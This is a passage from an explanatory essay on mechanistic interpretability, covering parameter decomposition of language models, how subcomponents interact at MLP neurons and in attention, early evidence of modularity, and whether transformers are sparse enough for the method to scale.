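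Suppose a circuit for arithmetic relies on a neuron that receives 2 from one of the circuit's subcomponents. If a circuit for French adds −3 on the same input, the neuron outputs zero and the arithmetic goes wrong. Training reduces such errors, so it discourages unrelated circuits from interacting nonlinearly when they are active together. Circuits that are never active together can share the neuron safely. The decomposition's test imposes a similar condition, since an unimportant subcomponent must not change the output by influencing an important one.

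This reasoning doesn't apply to related subcomponents, whose interaction may be the point of the computation. For example, a neuron that detects a phrase may need input from both words to activate. The reasoning probably also doesn't apply to subcomponents that matter on almost every input, because other circuits can adapt to an influence that is nearly always there, much as they adapt to a neuron's bias. In the second layer of the decomposed model, one query subcomponent mattered at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens across several heads.

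Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to measure the interactions at MLP neurons. They computed a table with a row and a column for each subcomponent that feeds an MLP layer. Each entry is the estimated strength of the interaction between two subcomponents, divided by that of the row's subcomponent with itself.

The table is not symmetric. Suppose a neuron receives 10 from subcomponent A and 1 from subcomponent B, and computes max(0, 10 + 1 − 5) = 6. Removing A reduces B's contribution from 1 to 0, while removing B reduces A's contribution from 6 to 5. The interaction effect is 1 in both cases, but B loses its whole contribution and A loses only a sixth, so B depends on A far more than A depends on B. This asymmetry is closer to one-way dependence than a plain interaction effect is, although neither subcomponent changes the other's activation.

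In the model's first layer, most entries were far below 1. When the researchers listed subcomponents of the same component next to each other, many of the large entries formed blocks along the diagonal, as in Simon's table of heat flows between cubicles. Many of the other large entries formed stripes, which came from a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly all the others. The second layer had many more large interactions, which the researchers think may mean that its decomposition went wrong.

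The pattern in the first layer is what we would expect if components were roughly modules, with a few shared parts. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that this evidence is preliminary and call the measure crude. It also doesn't show how much any interaction changes the model's output.

### What passes between modules made of parameters

A subcomponent reduces the incoming activations to a single number, which measures how far they lie along its reading direction, and then multiplies its writing direction by that number. The number acts as a mediating variable. If the writing direction of a subcomponent in one module overlaps with the reading direction of a subcomponent in another, the size of the overlap acts as the weight connecting them.

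In attention layers, the numbers multiply. Apart from scaling, the score that decides how much one token attends to another is the sum, over all pairs of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent, of

query number × strength of the pair × key number.

The strength is fixed for a given head and distance between the tokens. The model's second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs. One query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be", one key subcomponent responds to "it", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". If their numbers are 3 and 2 and the strength is 0.5, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Setting either number to zero removes this contribution, so the two subcomponents interact even though each reads its own token separately.

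The interface between modules now changes with the input. The 9,972 subcomponents in use form about 50 million pairs, but the 205 that matter at a typical position form only about 21,000. A researcher can ignore a connection whenever the subcomponent at either end doesn't matter. But an interface can involve few connections on each input and still involve many over the whole dataset, so explaining the model on all inputs requires knowing when each connection matters.

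The 2024 formula for the effective parameter count does not apply directly. It adds the counts of two modules because they share no parameters, but here a single weight can be the sum of contributions from several components. Changing that weight alone would alter all of them. Researchers can still change one component without changing the others. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues used this to manually edit the part of their model that predicts emoticons.

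### Are transformers sparse enough?

Parameter decomposition can simplify a network only if few of its mechanisms matter on each input. Studies of neurons give partial evidence that this condition holds. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as features from sparse dictionary learning. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

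The tested model has an unusual advantage, though. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. The test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and kept all the neurons in another expert that processes every token.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models use all their MLP neurons on every token, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still far above 7.8%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. If any two of those neurons might interact, the number of pairs to consider on one token was about 400 times as high.

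The test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which are not always the ones that matter most, so a better selection method might need fewer neurons. Many of the neurons might also belong to the same few components. Nobody has shown how the number of important parameter components per token grows with model size, since the largest language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in full has only 67 million parameters.

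Some critics doubt that the recent findings change the outlook much. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, estimated that people can so far explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Even a clear description of every neuron would not explain how thousands of them work together on a single token.
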